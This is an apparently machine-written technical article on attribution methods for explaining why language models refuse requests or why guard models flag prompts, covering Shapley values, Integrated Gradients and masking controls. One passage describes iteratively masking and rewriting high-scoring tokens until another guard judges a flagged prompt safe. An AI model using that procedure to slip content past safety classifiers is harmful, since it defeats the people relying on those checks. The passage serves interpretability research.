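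Kernel SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, usually needs fewer runs for similar accuracy. It masks many combinations of words and fits the resulting scores with a formula in which each word adds a fixed amount when present. The fit gives the most weight to combinations that keep almost all of the words or almost none. If all combinations are included, these weights make the fitted amounts exactly equal to the Shapley values. LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of formula with different weights, and its amounts generally aren't Shapley values.

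The analyst can also score phrases instead of words. Dividing a 30-word request into eight phrases reduces the exact calculation to 256 runs. Losing word-level detail is often acceptable for refusals, because a phrase such as "tangled mess of Christmas lights" conveys the harmless purpose as a unit. The analyst can then examine the words within any phrase that scores high.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids the exponential computation by replacing the language model with a stand-in that predicts each token from similar stored examples. Exact Shapley values are much faster to compute for the stand-in. However, these values explain the original model only to the extent that the stand-in behaves like it.

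Like leave-one-out, random orders, Kernel SHAP and phrase scoring need only the score. Masked text is a bigger problem for them than for leave-one-out, because most of the combinations remove many words at once. A guard's score for "How strangle of ?" may reveal little about how it handles real requests.

### Integrated Gradients

An analyst with access to a model's weights can score all the words at once instead of masking them one at a time. A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The gradient measures how quickly the refusal score would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, regardless of how many words there are.

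The gradient can be zero even when the words matter a great deal. Take a score that rises as two cues are added but can't go above 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2).$$

The score is 0 with neither cue, at $(0, 0)$, and 1 with both, at $(1, 1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the cues sum to 2, well past the limit, so a slight change to either doesn't change the score and the gradient is zero for both. This effect is called saturation. Leave-one-out also gives zero for each cue, because the score stays at 1 when only one is removed. The function is an idealised version of guard A.

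Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along the whole route from a baseline to the real input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives input number $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A word's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding.

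In the example, the route from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each cue is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and zero after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each cue, and the two integrals add up to the score's full rise from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients still doesn't distinguish the guards, though. An idealised guard B, which needs both cues, has the score $x_1 x_2$. Sarpong and Commey use this function as their running example, and Integrated Gradients from $(0,0)$ again gives 0.5 to each cue. They also show that the second cue gets all the credit when the baseline is $(1, 0)$, which already contains the first cue. With the same baseline, both cues get zero for the idealised guard A, because its score is already at its maximum. So a harmless prompt containing the keyword can be a more informative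 baseline than an empty one, if the analyst already suspects the keyword.

Saturation is common in confident guards. If a guard calculates its unsafe probability $p$ from the difference between two logits, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of that difference. At $p = 0.999$, this factor is about 0.001. Measuring each word's contribution to the logit difference instead of to $p$ avoids this saturation, but not the saturation that arises inside the model when one cue is enough to trigger the flag.

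Sundararajan and colleagues approximated the integral in Integrated Gradients by computing gradients at evenly spaced points. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The number of points doesn't depend directly on the length of the prompt, but each point takes longer to compute for a long prompt. For a prompt of 2,000 words, leave-one-out would need 2,001 runs, while Integrated Gradients might need only 300 forward and backward passes.

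For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline in which every embedding consists of zeros. No real word has such an embedding, but the paper argues that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. The points between the baseline and the actual input don't correspond to real words either. The gradients at the halfway point therefore show how the model responds when the embedding of "strangle" is halved, an input it never received in training.

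The method can still find cues that an analyst would not have thought to test. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words were sensible, such as "how many" for questions with numerical answers. But the name "charles" pushed the model towards predicting a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of a coincidence in the training data.

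### When the scores should add up

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's score for the real input and its score for the baseline. In the two-guard example, that difference is 0.85. Shapley values add up to it exactly, and so do Integrated Gradients scores if the model's score changes smoothly enough along the route. Leave-one-out scores don't, since they add up to 0.10 for guard A and 1.70 for guard B. A keyword's Shapley value can therefore be described as half of the rise in the score, but its leave-one-out score can't.

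Completeness is useful mainly for catching errors in the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum with the actual difference and use more points if the two don't roughly match. A matching sum doesn't show that the method divided the credit correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a broad class of complete methods can do no better than guessing at what happens when a feature changes.

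For some models, using more points doesn't make the attribution scores add up to the change in the model's score. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the router may switch a token from one expert to another, which can make the model's score jump. The gradients on either side don't include the jump, so the attribution scores leave out that part of the change.

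Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B using 60 factual questions, comparing the sum of the attribution scores with the actual change in the model's score. When the router chose experts afresh at every point, the median gap between the two was 56% of the actual change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding more points didn't steadily reduce it.

Nguyen then used the same experts at every point, the ones the router had chosen for the real input. The median gap fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. The gap was smaller than with fresh routing for all 60 questions at 50 points, and for 57 of them at 200. Small trials with two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed the same general pattern. To check the code, Nguyen also ran it on a simple linear model, where the sum was correct to within 0.001%.

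Scores computed with the experts fixed can leave out part of a word's effect on the real model. If removing "strangle" would send the rest of the request to different experts, for example, these scores don't include the effect of that switch. Shapley values avoid this problem because they come from actual scores rather than gradients. Within each order, the rises always add up to the total, even if the router switches experts along the way.

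Incomplete scores can still rank words usefully. When Nguyen removed tokens from OLMoE's input in order of their attribution scores, the model's score fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the tokens being explained. Adding tokens back in order did better than random orders for 78%. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. An analyst might therefore reasonably use Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model to choose words for further testing, but shouldn't report that a word accounts for, say, 40% of a refusal.

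### Choosing a method

SHAP has a modest advantage in comparisons on refusals and harm flags. Yuan and colleagues used three methods to find the tokens that triggered false refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP's accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Integrated Gradients and 0.71 for masking one token at a time. Redundant triggers might explain some of SHAP's lead over masking. The comparison covers only one model.

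Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested SHAP and LIME on small guards they had trained. On one test set, they compared the words each method highlighted with the words labeled as making the prompt unsafe. SHAP scored 41 to 46 and LIME 31 to 32 on F1, a measure of accuracy that goes up to 100. However, another language model had chosen the labeled words, so the test measured how plausible the highlights were, not whether the guard relied on those words. If a guard relied on a proxy and SHAP correctly exposed it, SHAP's score would fall.

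Islam and Surdeanu's own guard scored up to 80 on the same test because they trained it to label the unsafe words along with its verdict. It needs only one run per prompt, which is attractive for anyone building a new guard, but it can't explain an existing one. Masking the word it ranked highest reduced the larger version's F1 for detecting unsafe prompts from 88 to 66. A guard that judged intent well could show the same drop, because the top-ranked word in a harmful prompt is often much of what makes the prompt harmful.

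In practice, the choice depends mostly on what access the analyst has and how long the prompt is.

| Method | Runs for $n$ words | Runs for the request about the lights | Access needed | Scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 12 | Score only | No |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 2,048 | Score only | Yes |
| Shapley values from 100 orders | About $100n$ | 1,002 | Score only | Yes |
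| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300, forwards and backwards | 20 to 300 | Weights | Approximately, but often not on mixture-of-experts models |

If a model returns only text, the main constraint is the number of replies needed. With 20 replies per version, leave-one-out on the request about the lights takes 240 replies, and exact Shapley values take more than 40,000. Dividing the request into four phrases reduces these totals to 100 and 320, so exact Shapley values are also practical in this case.

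If the model or guard returns a score, leave-one-out is a good place to start. When it gives every word a low score even though the guard is confident, several cues are probably each enough on their own, as in guard A. Masking words two at a time would reveal this for a pair of cues, and takes 55 more runs for the 11-part request or 435 for a 30-word request. If three or more cues can substitute for one another, sampled Shapley values or Kernel SHAP are a better choice.

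Access to the model's weights makes Integrated Gradients practical for prompts of hundreds or thousands of words. The analyst can then mask the ten or twenty highest-scoring words one at a time to check whether they affect the refusal score. Attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each token when processing another, take even less computation to obtain. But *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers moved from attention weights to methods that also account for other parts of the model.

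When a document is long and the analyst can't access the model's weights, it makes sense to start with large pieces. *TracLLM* scores groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups and divides them further, which avoids running the model for every sentence in the parts that don't matter. An analyst could do much the same by hand with a flagged 50-page report, scoring its sections first, then the paragraphs of the highest-scoring section, and finally individual words.

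## Removing words without creating a different test

Deleting "strangle" from the request about the lights leaves "How do I a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" If the refusal score falls, the model may have been reacting to the verb, or it may respond differently to a broken sentence. Leave-one-out and Shapley values can't distinguish between these explanations, because both use the edited prompt's score without accounting for its broken grammar.

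Removing parts of an input can greatly lower a model's accuracy just by making the input look unfamiliar, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) found with image classifiers. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with a uniform value cut a network's accuracy on a standard photo collection from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the photos.

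Researchers call it the out-of-distribution problem when an edited input is unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the change in score is a real response to the edited input, but argue that the resulting explanation doesn't reflect what people expect it to, which is what the model learned from its data. Suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an analyst then replaces each word with a mask token that never appeared in the training data. Every masked input is now identical, and the classifier's response to it depends largely on its random starting weights and the developer's settings. Every attribution score is measured against that response.

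A deletion test shows how the model handles a broken request. It is good evidence that the model relies on the deleted word only if the model would treat a normal request without that word roughly the same way.

### When damage favours one verdict

Damage can push a model consistently towards one verdict, as well as adding noise. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In their example, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but changes its verdict to "healthy" when someone blacks out irrelevant parts of the image and leaves the tumour visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model gives each verdict on ordinary inputs and on randomly masked copies.

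For a guard model, harmless prompts make a better test than harmful ones, because masking words in a harmful prompt often removes the harmful content, and the guard should then flag fewer of them. If a guard flags 2% of harmless prompts as written and 15% after random masking, the damage to the text is probably causing the extra flags. Deleting "strangle" would then lower the unsafe probability by removing the verb but raise it by breaking the sentence, so the word's attribution score would be too low.

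Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its output logits, so that its predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals as closely as possible. They tested this on medical data, including exam questions given to Llama-3.1-8B with some words replaced by a placeholder. The bias varied with the share of the input masked, and a separate adjustment for each share worked better than a single one.

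For harm flags, the correction may remove some of the masked words' real effect along with the bias, because it is fitted to restore the original verdict even when those words were the reason for it. Fitting it only on harmless prompts might help, but a guard that labels nearly all of those safe would provide few examples of prompts flagged as harmful.

### Five ways to remove one word

The edited prompt depends on how the analyst removes the word. In the table, the box stands for a mask token, a special symbol that marks missing text.

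| Method | What the model receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | How do I a tangled mess of Christmas lights? | The grammar breaks, the prompt gets shorter and later words move forward |
| Mask token | How do I ▢ a tangled mess of Christmas lights? | The length stays about the same, but the symbol may mean nothing to the model |
| Neutral word | How do I handle a tangled mess of Christmas lights? | The grammar survives, but "handle" adds a meaning of its own |
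| Fluent infilling | How do I store a tangled mess of Christmas lights? | The sentence reads well, but another model has chosen a new purpose |
| Blocked attention | The original text, with later words unable to draw on "strangle" | The text and positions stay the same, but the model has an internal gap it may never have met in training |

A neutral word gives the most natural result here, but the score then measures the effect of using "strangle" instead of "handle", and "fight" might give a different score. Infilling has a similar problem because the model fills the gap based on the rest of the request. It will probably produce something people do with Christmas lights. In the request about the person, it might produce "comfort" or "kill", either of which does much more to the request than remove "strangle". Averaging over many infills makes the score depend less on any one of them but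 requires more runs.

Blocking attention to a word requires access to the model's internals. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method because deleting a word would shift the other words and might change how the text splits into tokens. The block should apply both while the model reads the request and while it writes the reply. Otherwise, "tangled" and "lights" may already carry information about "strangle" before the reply begins.

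*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. That is safe to assume only for models trained on masked text, such as the many older classifiers that learned by guessing hidden words. Most chat models learned by predicting the next token, which would have taught them little about what a mask token means.

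Hase and colleagues compared four of the five kinds of removal, leaving out the neutral word, and also tested replacing a token's embedding with zeros. They trained ten copies each of two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on two text datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Blocked attention and the mask token reduced accuracy least. On movie reviews, deletion reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did, and zeros reduced BERT's by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over fluent infills was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

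When 80% of a review is missing, the infilling model has to invent most of it, and the invented review may express a different opinion. Accuracy would then fall even if the classifier classified the new text correctly, so the poor result for infilling doesn't necessarily mean that fluent text confuses a classifier. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained on masked text, so the good result for the mask token may not carry over to a chat model.

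### Training the model on masked text

A more thorough solution is to train the model on masked text, as Madsen and colleagues did with their own language model. They consider an attribution score faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of edited input that defines the score, a condition they call validity.

Hase and colleagues met the validity condition by adding a heavily masked copy of every training example, with the same label. Accuracy on unmasked text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

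In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. This didn't reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on unmasked text on 16 datasets. They also tested the model with every word masked, leaving only the length of the text. A classifier should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary training, but not after masked training. To check partly masked texts, they compared the model's internal activity on them with its activity on randomly masked validation texts, and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

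A company building a new guard could do the same fairly easily, but retraining an existing guard might change which cues it relies on. For chat models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest explaining in the prompt that some content has been redacted. But a model might find a redacted request suspicious, so the analyst should add the same explanation to the unmasked request before comparing scores.

### Masking and then retraining

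Hooker and colleagues used retraining to test the attribution methods themselves. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that a method ranks highest in every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after random removal. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third common method did no better than choosing pixels at random.

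ROAR can't explain an individual refusal because it measures whether the removed information was useful to a newly trained model, while the auditor wants to know what the existing model used. It can also miss information that appears twice. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a movie "great" and then says the writer "liked it". If a method ranks only "great" highly, the retrained model can still classify the review correctly from "liked". The paper's version of ROAR masks the top-ranked tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores and repeats, so that "liked" can rank highest once "great" is masked.

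With this correction, they compared four attribution methods on eight datasets and two types of model. No method was consistently best, and Integrated Gradients was rarely worth using over a plain gradient, since it takes about 50 times the computation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR has a persistent bias related to blurriness, so retraining doesn't compare image methods neutrally either.

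### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Attribution scores can also be checked without retraining, by removing or keeping several top-ranked words at once. Let $T$ be the top-ranked words, $x_{\setminus T}$ the prompt without them and $x_T$ the prompt with *only* them. Then

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus T}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_T).$$

High comprehensiveness means removing the chosen words lowers the score a lot. Despite the name, low sufficiency is good, because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the original score. Hase and colleagues average each measure over several sizes of $T$, from 5% to 50% of the text.

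Together, the two measures can distinguish the two guards that tied on Shapley values. When $T$ is the keyword, both measures are 0.05 for guard A, because the keyword is enough for a flag but not necessary. Both are 0.85 for guard B, because the keyword is necessary but not enough.

Unfamiliar text can inflate comprehensiveness scores. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The best sets from a random search scored 55.8 points on ordinary models but only 31.6 on models trained with masked text. They conclude that the ordinary models scored higher partly because strange inputs can make a model's confidence extremely high or low. Measuring sufficiency usually requires even stranger inputs, since keeping 10% of a 30-word request leaves three disconnected words.

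Deletion and insertion curves show the same information step by step. For a deletion curve, the analyst removes words one step at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the score after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty or fully masked prompt and adds the words back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and has a small area under it, while the insertion curve rises quickly and has a large one. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that accept images, saves computation by dividing the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups, so each curve takes at most 21 runs. It never removes the chat template and keeps the model's written reasoning fixed.

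It also ranks tokens by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. For a refusal, this might mean deleting "Christmas" early, which could raise the refusal score and make a good ranking look bad. In 2023 experiments by Madsen and colleagues, keeping the sign of leave-one-out scores raised the scores' measured faithfulness on movie reviews from 16.6 to 51.6. Part of that gain came from masking words in an order that could push the model to the opposite label.

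The replacement affects the curves as well, so *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing attribution methods only under identical edits.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Even when removed words are all replaced in the same way, a comparison between attribution methods can be unfair if one method's scores keep more words in the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, rather than removing a fixed set of words, and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. The soft comprehensiveness test does the reverse. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps nearly the whole text in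 the sufficiency test, and can do well without finding the important words.

On movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words on average and got 0.089. Of the eight methods in this test, only Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, and it kept 62 words.

Their remedy is to compare methods only when they keep the same expected share of the words, $\pi$. They raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

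$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 keep 0.84 words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which keep 1.4 words. The order of the words doesn't change. The analyst repeats the test for many values of $\pi$ and compares the areas under the resulting curves.

Huang and Chan did this for nine methods, two models and five datasets, using values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. Random scores now came last on average sufficiency for both models, as they should, and no method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one of them, however, three other methods had higher averages when a single dataset of yes-or-no questions was excluded.

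Most methods did not beat random scores with small amounts of text, only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. The methods may have ranked the wrong words highest, or the models may have needed more context to do the task at all. Controlling the amount of text also doesn't make the input natural, because the test still replaces embeddings with zeros, which did much more damage than a mask token in the experiments by Hase and colleagues. Huang and Chan didn't test refusals or harm flags.

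### Masking and infilling a flagged prompt

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, is unusually well suited to masking because it learned by reconstructing hidden words. To judge a prompt, it compares how well the prompt's words fit the labels "unsafe" and "safe". The researchers used leave-one-out to find the tokens that contributed most to the unsafe score, masked them, and had LLaDA-Guard fill the gaps with the label set to "safe". They repeated this until another guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, judged the prompt safe or the editing budget ran out.

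With a budget of five, choosing tokens by leave-one-out made 60.7% of prompts safe, averaged over three datasets. Choosing them by LLaDA-Guard's attention weights made 53.0% safe, and the best result using another guard's attention weights was 52.1%. With a budget of one, leave-one-out had a much larger lead over LLaDA-Guard's attention weights, at 37.6% to 21.3%.

The results behind the average varied widely by dataset. Leave-one-out made 99% of prompts safe on XSTest, a set of short prompts for testing false refusals, but 55% on ToxicChat and 17% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. LLaDA-Guard's attention weights also reached 99% on XSTest, so the choice between the two methods made no difference there by the end. The experiment didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, which would have shown how much of the success came from the rewriting alone.

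A successful rewrite also doesn't show that the guard relied on a proxy. One rewrite changed a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world into a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe, which removed both the alarming phrase and the destructive purpose.

### Redundant cues and long conversations

When either of two cues is enough to trigger a refusal, as in guard A, the analyst has to mask both. If a request mentions "strangling" in one sentence and "choking" in the next, it makes sense to mask all such words together. If the analyst doesn't know which words belong together, recomputing the scores after each removal can help, because the second cue will score highly once the first is gone. A beam search keeps several promising removal orders at once, so a poor first choice is less likely to spoil the result. In Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's experiments,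 it raised the measured faithfulness on the movie reviews from 51.6 to 56.4.

Redundancy is more common in conversations. A final message such as "now write out the steps" may be harmful only because of what came before. The model's earlier replies also complicate the test because, like written reasoning, they may repeat what the user's messages contained. After removing words from an earlier message, an analyst can keep the replies to it when testing a guard that judges a finished transcript, but has to generate them again to learn whether the conversation would have gone the same way.

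Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, did this for thousands of conversations. They replaced a suspicious message with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the discussion so far, kept the user's other messages and regenerated the replies. They counted the message as strong evidence if an unsafety score, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell by at least 0.40. They discarded any trial in which rerunning the *unedited* conversation didn't reproduce the original. They also replaced phrases they expected not to matter, and kept these as negative controls only if the score moved by less than 0.15.

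They then trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to find such evidence, and tested it on 926 conversations that Llama Guard had flagged. Deleting the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest changed 50.6% of the verdicts to safe. Deleting the same number of random words changed 17.7%, and deleting words from a list of alarming terms changed 7.2%. About a third of the effect of deleting MTAG-Probe's choices could therefore come from removing that much text, regardless of which words were removed.

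Random deletion had an even larger effect when the researchers regenerated the replies. Deleting the words MTAG-Probe chose led to a safe ending in 84.3% of the conversations that had ended in an unsafe reply, and deleting random words did so in about half. Without the random comparison, an analyst would have greatly overestimated how much the choice of words mattered.

To check whether deletion itself was responsible, Subramanian and colleagues also replaced each letter of the chosen words with a space. This changed 50.0% of MTAG-Probe's own verdicts, compared with 48.4% for deletion. The similar rates make it unlikely that the result depended on the text's length in characters. But both edits leave broken sentences, which could also have changed the verdicts.

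### Controls for a masking test

For a single refusal, four controls cover most of these problems.

- Remove random words of similar number, length and grammatical type, since losing a verb usually does more damage than losing "a". If the chosen words lower the refusal score more than all of 20 random sets do, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%.
- Use several replacements. If deleting "strangle" lowers the refusal score by 3.5, but "handle", "fix" and "tidy" each lower it by about 0.5, most of the deletion effect probably came from breaking the sentence.
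- Make the same edit in a request that the model answers. If deleting "untangle" from "How do I untangle a mess of Christmas lights?" raises the refusal score, the model treats the damage itself as a reason to refuse.
- Ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test whether the edited prompt reads naturally and what it asks for. Fluency isn't enough, because "How do I burn a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" reads perfectly well and introduces a new danger.

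## How far attribution scores can be trusted

An alarming keyword can have the same Shapley value for two guards that respond very differently to a harmless prompt containing it, as with guards A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such ties are unavoidable for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods. For any difference in behaviour an analyst wants to detect, some models differ in that way and get the same score.

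### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate contribution from each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's contribution were the whole model.

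Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's output changes when one feature changes a little, and has only the attribution scores to go on. Sensitivity is the probability that the analyst reports an effect when there is one, and specificity is the probability of reporting none when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each over all the models that fit the description, and prove that

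$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and reports an effect at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These add up to 1, which is already the limit, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary within some range around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the real input and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Purely linear models don't, but most attribution methods describe them correctly.

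The idea of the proof can be shown with a model that has one feature, whose real value is 1 and baseline value is 0. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whichever method the analyst uses. Three models whose output is 0 at the baseline and 0.9 at the real input therefore all give the feature a score of 0.9, even if they respond differently to small changes from the real input. In the first, the output climbs in a straight line, so increasing the feature a little increases the output. In the second, it reaches 0.9 halfway and stays flat, so a small change has no effect. In the third, it overshoots to 1.0 and then slopes down to 0.9, so increasing the feature a little lowers the output.

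Conversely, two models that behave identically near the real input can get any two scores, because their outputs at the baseline can be anything. The general proof works by choosing a behaviour near the input and a score, then changing the model far from the input until it has both. Linearity extends this result to inputs with many features, because a model that depends on only one feature must get the same score for that feature as the one-feature model would.

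A spurious feature is one that the model should ignore, such as a proxy in a refused request. The theorem implies that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores can't reliably show whether the model ignores it. The output may be sensitive to a feature that scores zero, and increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers nevertheless concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival.

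### What the theorem leaves open

A guarantee that attribution scores work for every possible model is a demanding standard, because the models that defeat the scores may be contrived and training may rarely produce anything like them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this objection by averaging over a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, the sign of the attribution score doesn't match the direction of the model's response for between 25% and 50% of these models. This is evidence that the scores can fail even on simple models, though a polynomial in one variable is very different from a guard model.

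The theorem also doesn't apply to leave-one-out, LIME or the plain gradient, because none of them is complete. For small enough changes, the gradient can be used to answer the question about an effect perfectly, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients still can't. This is of limited use for refusals, because the analyst wants to know what happens when a word such as "strangle" changes, and a tiny change to its embedding doesn't turn it into another word.

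The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but text is discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof carries over to discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. A word that is simply present or absent can take only two. If a guard depends on one such word and the baseline is its absence, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of removing it, so the problem does not arise. The problem returns once a guard depends on two words, as guards A and B do. Each position in a prompt can also hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so the theorem probably does apply when scores computed against a mask token are used to judge whether changing "strangle" to "handle" matters.

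### Trained networks and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as wine and credit applications, and three were image collections. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attribution scores could predict whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

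SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, though, and one pixel rarely matters much. The experiments didn't include text, where the scores might do better because a word usually carries far more of the meaning of a request than a pixel does of an image.

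Their alternative is to skip the scores, change the feature and run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than some known rate $L$. If the analyst makes $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ to one feature, the probability of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and the test never reports an effect where there is none. With $L = 1$, changes of up to 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs are enough for a detection probability above 90%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same detection probability takes roughly 20,000 runs.

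Direct querying tests a suspected word in a refused request by swapping it and checking whether the model still refuses. This takes very little compute for one word, but ten suspected cues, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. Attribution can still be worth computing to decide which few cues to test, provided that it tends to rank the right ones near the top.

### Planted cues in images

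To test whether attribution does that, researchers need a model for which they know the right answer. They can get one by building a proxy into the training data and confirming that the model uses it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this for classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

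They counted a model as relying on the planted cue if adding the cue to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the planted class. For comparison, they used normal models, for which the figure was below 10%. They then computed attribution maps with four gradient-based methods and measured each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity.

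When the models relied on the tag and the images contained it, the methods highlighted it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 on the hand X-rays, 0.47 on the knee X-rays and 0.79 on the dog photos. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models, which ignored it, with Integrated Gradients scoring 0.46, 0.41 and 0.77. On the dog photos, Integrated Gradients highlighted the tag almost equally whether or not the model used it. The plain gradient was worse, scoring 0.71 for the models that used the tag and 0.76 for the ones that didn't.

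A highlight on the word "strangle" is the text equivalent of this. Anyone who already suspected the word would see the highlight as a discovery, but they might see much the same highlight for a model whose output doesn't depend on the word.

The methods were even less useful for finding a cue that nobody suspected. An analyst who doesn't know about the tag will probably inspect ordinary images, and a map of an untagged image has no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, maps of untagged images differed considerably between the models that relied on the tag and the normal ones, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But someone checking a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and the difference wouldn't identify a hospital tag as the cause. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even in images that contained it.

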